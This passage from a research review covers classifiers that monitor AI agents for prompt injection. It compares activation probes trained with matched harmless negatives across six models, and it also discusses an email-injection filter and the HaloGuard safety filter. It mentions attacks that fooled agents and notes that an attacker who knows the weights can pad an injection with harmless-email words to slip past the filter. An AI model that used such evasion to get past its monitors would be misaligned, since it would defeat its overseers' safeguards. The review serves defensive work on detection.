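The matched negatives here are clean twins, which make position uninformative when added to the training data, and look-alikes, which do the same for formatting. Kale and Vishwanath added both, along with other moments from clean runs and some plain-text attacks. They also replaced the probe's training method with logistic regression that penalises large weights. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained the new classifier on the old data too. The table gives the share of cases flagged, as a median across the six models, in applications that appeared in training.

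| Classifier and data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe, standard data | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |

The new examples account for about two thirds of the improvement on clean twins and nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes. False alarms on harmless instructions also fell sharply, although the training data contained no such instructions. Detection of plain-text attacks barely changed.

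The new classifier helped more with catching attacks that had fooled the agent. At a threshold that flagged 1% of normal material in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of these attacks. The new classifier caught 91% when trained on the old data and 95% when trained with the matched negatives.

Kale and Vishwanath then added each type of example by itself. The new classifier's figures for standard data differ slightly here because this test used a different layer of the model.

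| Added to the standard data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Harmless instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| Clean moments from other positions | 45% | 94% | 80% |
| Clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Clean twins and look-alikes | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Adding clean twins mainly corrected the probe's reliance on position, and adding look-alikes mainly corrected its reliance on formatting. A developer who noticed only the reliance on position and added only clean twins would still have a probe that flagged 89% of look-alikes. The twins helped much more than the same number of clean moments from other positions, so the match itself also mattered.

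### How far the repair carries over

The matched negatives, the harmless look-alikes added to training, all used one attack format. Kale and Vishwanath also tested harmless notices in two formats that appeared only in attacks in the training data, a "TODO" prefix and a fake system message. The probe flagged 92% of these notices when trained on standard data and 49% when trained with the matched negatives. With the matched negatives, it had learned something general about formatting, but it still often treated the unmatched formats as evidence of an attack.

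In applications absent from training, false alarms stayed low, at 6% for clean twins and 10% for look-alikes. But at the default threshold the probe caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probe, because the matched negatives had lowered its scores overall. To correct for this, the next table shows the share of formatted attacks each probe caught when its threshold was set to flag 5% of clean twins.

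| Model | Standard probe | New classifier, matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78% | 96% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 30% | 82% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23% | 31% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 91% | 91% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 62% | 58% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 59% | 54% |

Two models improved greatly, the rest changed little, and the probe for Qwen3.5 remained poor. So a developer can't assume that a repair tested on one model and product will work on another.

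The method also works on classifiers other than probes. Kale and Vishwanath trained a filter that weighs only the words and word pairs in the latest material the agent read. The filter has no information about position in the conversation, but it learned the formatting cue and flagged 81% of look-alikes in familiar applications. Training with the matched negatives reduced this to 4%, but also reduced detection of plain-text attacks from 92% to 85%. The filter's threshold didn't transfer to new applications, where it caught only 38% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 82% for the probe.

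Raising the threshold is the obvious patch for a probe with too many false alarms, and here it worked fairly well. When the threshold was set using normal material from familiar applications, the standard and repaired probes sent about the same number of items to the second check. However, the standard probe still flagged 22% of look-alikes, compared with 2% for the repaired one. On harmless instructions, the rates were closer, at 14% for the standard probe and 12% for the repaired one. The matched negatives would therefore save the most work where ordinary traffic contains text formatted like an attack.

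### Harmless twins for larger filters

Adding training examples worked better than raising the threshold for one email filter. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) trained a linear filter on two collections of attacks. It flagged 65.2% of the harmless prompts in NotInject, the dataset built around trigger words. When they raised its threshold to reduce this rate to about 5%, it caught only 36.9% of the attacks in one of the collections. Adding NotInject prompts to the training data instead cut false alarms to 0.6%, while F1 on that same collection fell only from 0.770 to 0.730.

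The 0.6% probably overstates how well the repair worked, because the new training examples and the test prompts came from the same dataset. Shire and Kim's retrained filter improved only on prompts written in the same style as its new examples. A cue can also make an attack look harmless. Hashmi and colleagues found that an attacker who knows their full system's weights can hide an attack by padding it with words the system associates with harmless email.

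*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies pairing to a general safety filter trained on 1.23 million prompts. Its developers divided harmful requests into about 2,400 narrow topics and wrote harmless counterparts for each topic. Each counterpart keeps the subject and, where possible, the alarming vocabulary, but changes the purpose. For example, a request about arson might become a question about how investigators recognise an accelerant. The source data contain 155,769 of these counterparts. The developers also applied disguises such as role-play and code formatting to both harmful and harmless prompts, so that a disguise alone would not predict the label.

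The smaller of its two models has 0.8 billion parameters and averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, ahead of 87.0 for the best competing filter. The smaller model flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts. The main results don't compare it with the same model trained without the twins, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the pairing. The training set also differed from those of competing filters in size, topics and share of ordinary harmless prompts.

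New training data can also create a spurious cue, as happened during the development of HaloGuard. An early version was trained on translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, so it learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The developers then translated both harmful and harmless prompts, which reduced the fault but did not remove it. The smaller model still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones, compared with 22.5% in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

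The developers blame thin coverage of harmful prompts, which make up a smaller share of the training data in Indic and Southeast Asian languages than in English. That can't be the whole explanation, because the share is even smaller in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Balancing the labels within a language evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier will ignore the language.

### Cost and reach compared with patches

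The table compares what each method required and which cues remained or appeared afterwards.

| Method | New training texts | Must someone know the cue? | Cue that remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-edited film reviews | 1,707 | No | Possibly the editors' habits |
| Hand-edited inference pairs | 6,664 | No | Negation, which became stronger |
| RAZOR's rewriting | None, since it replaces existing texts | No | At least 60% of the negation words |
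| Matched negatives for probes | About 1,900 to 2,500 per model, counting repeats | Yes | Formats without look-alikes |
| NotInject prompts for the email filter | At most 339 | Yes, as a list of trigger words | Words typical of harmless email |
| HaloGuard's harmless twins | 155,769 | Partly | Non-Latin script |

A patch usually takes less work than new training examples when a developer can find the cue in the text. Masking actors' names, for example, requires no new examples and completely removes the influence of every name the mask catches. New training examples are more useful when the cue isn't a particular word. No mask can remove an agent's position in a conversation, because position isn't part of the text. Concept erasure might remove it from the activations, but Kale and Vishwanath didn't test that.

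The resources needed also depend on what the developer has to train. A probe is separate from the agent it monitors, so retraining it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, much as a patch would. Producing several probes for each of six models took about 170 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it spent running the agents and recording their activations. The smaller HaloGuard model trained for eight hours on two high-end processors, after its developers had written and checked more than a million examples. Hand editing was cheap by comparison, at $10,778 for the whole study of reviews and inference pairs, but the inference results suggest that more edits of the same kind would not have helped much.

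Methods that don't require knowing the cue apply more widely but gave weaker or less predictable results. Matched negatives gave the largest measured reductions, but only after someone had identified position and formatting as the cues. Warstadt and colleagues had found that a few counterexamples per thousand training examples can be enough to stop a well-pretrained model from relying on a surface rule. The probe results suggest that these counterexamples also have to match the attacks in the right respect.

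A retrained classifier needs testing for cues that the new examples didn't remove. AgentDojo uses the same attacker's bank account or email address throughout an application, and that string appears in attacks but not in clean twins or look-alikes. Kale and Vishwanath acknowledge that the probes may detect some attacks in familiar applications by recognising this string. In new applications, which don't share these strings, the repaired probes still ranked attacks above their clean twins 92% of the time, compared with 98% in familiar ones. A fraud warning that quotes the attacker's account number would be a suitable look-alike for this cue.
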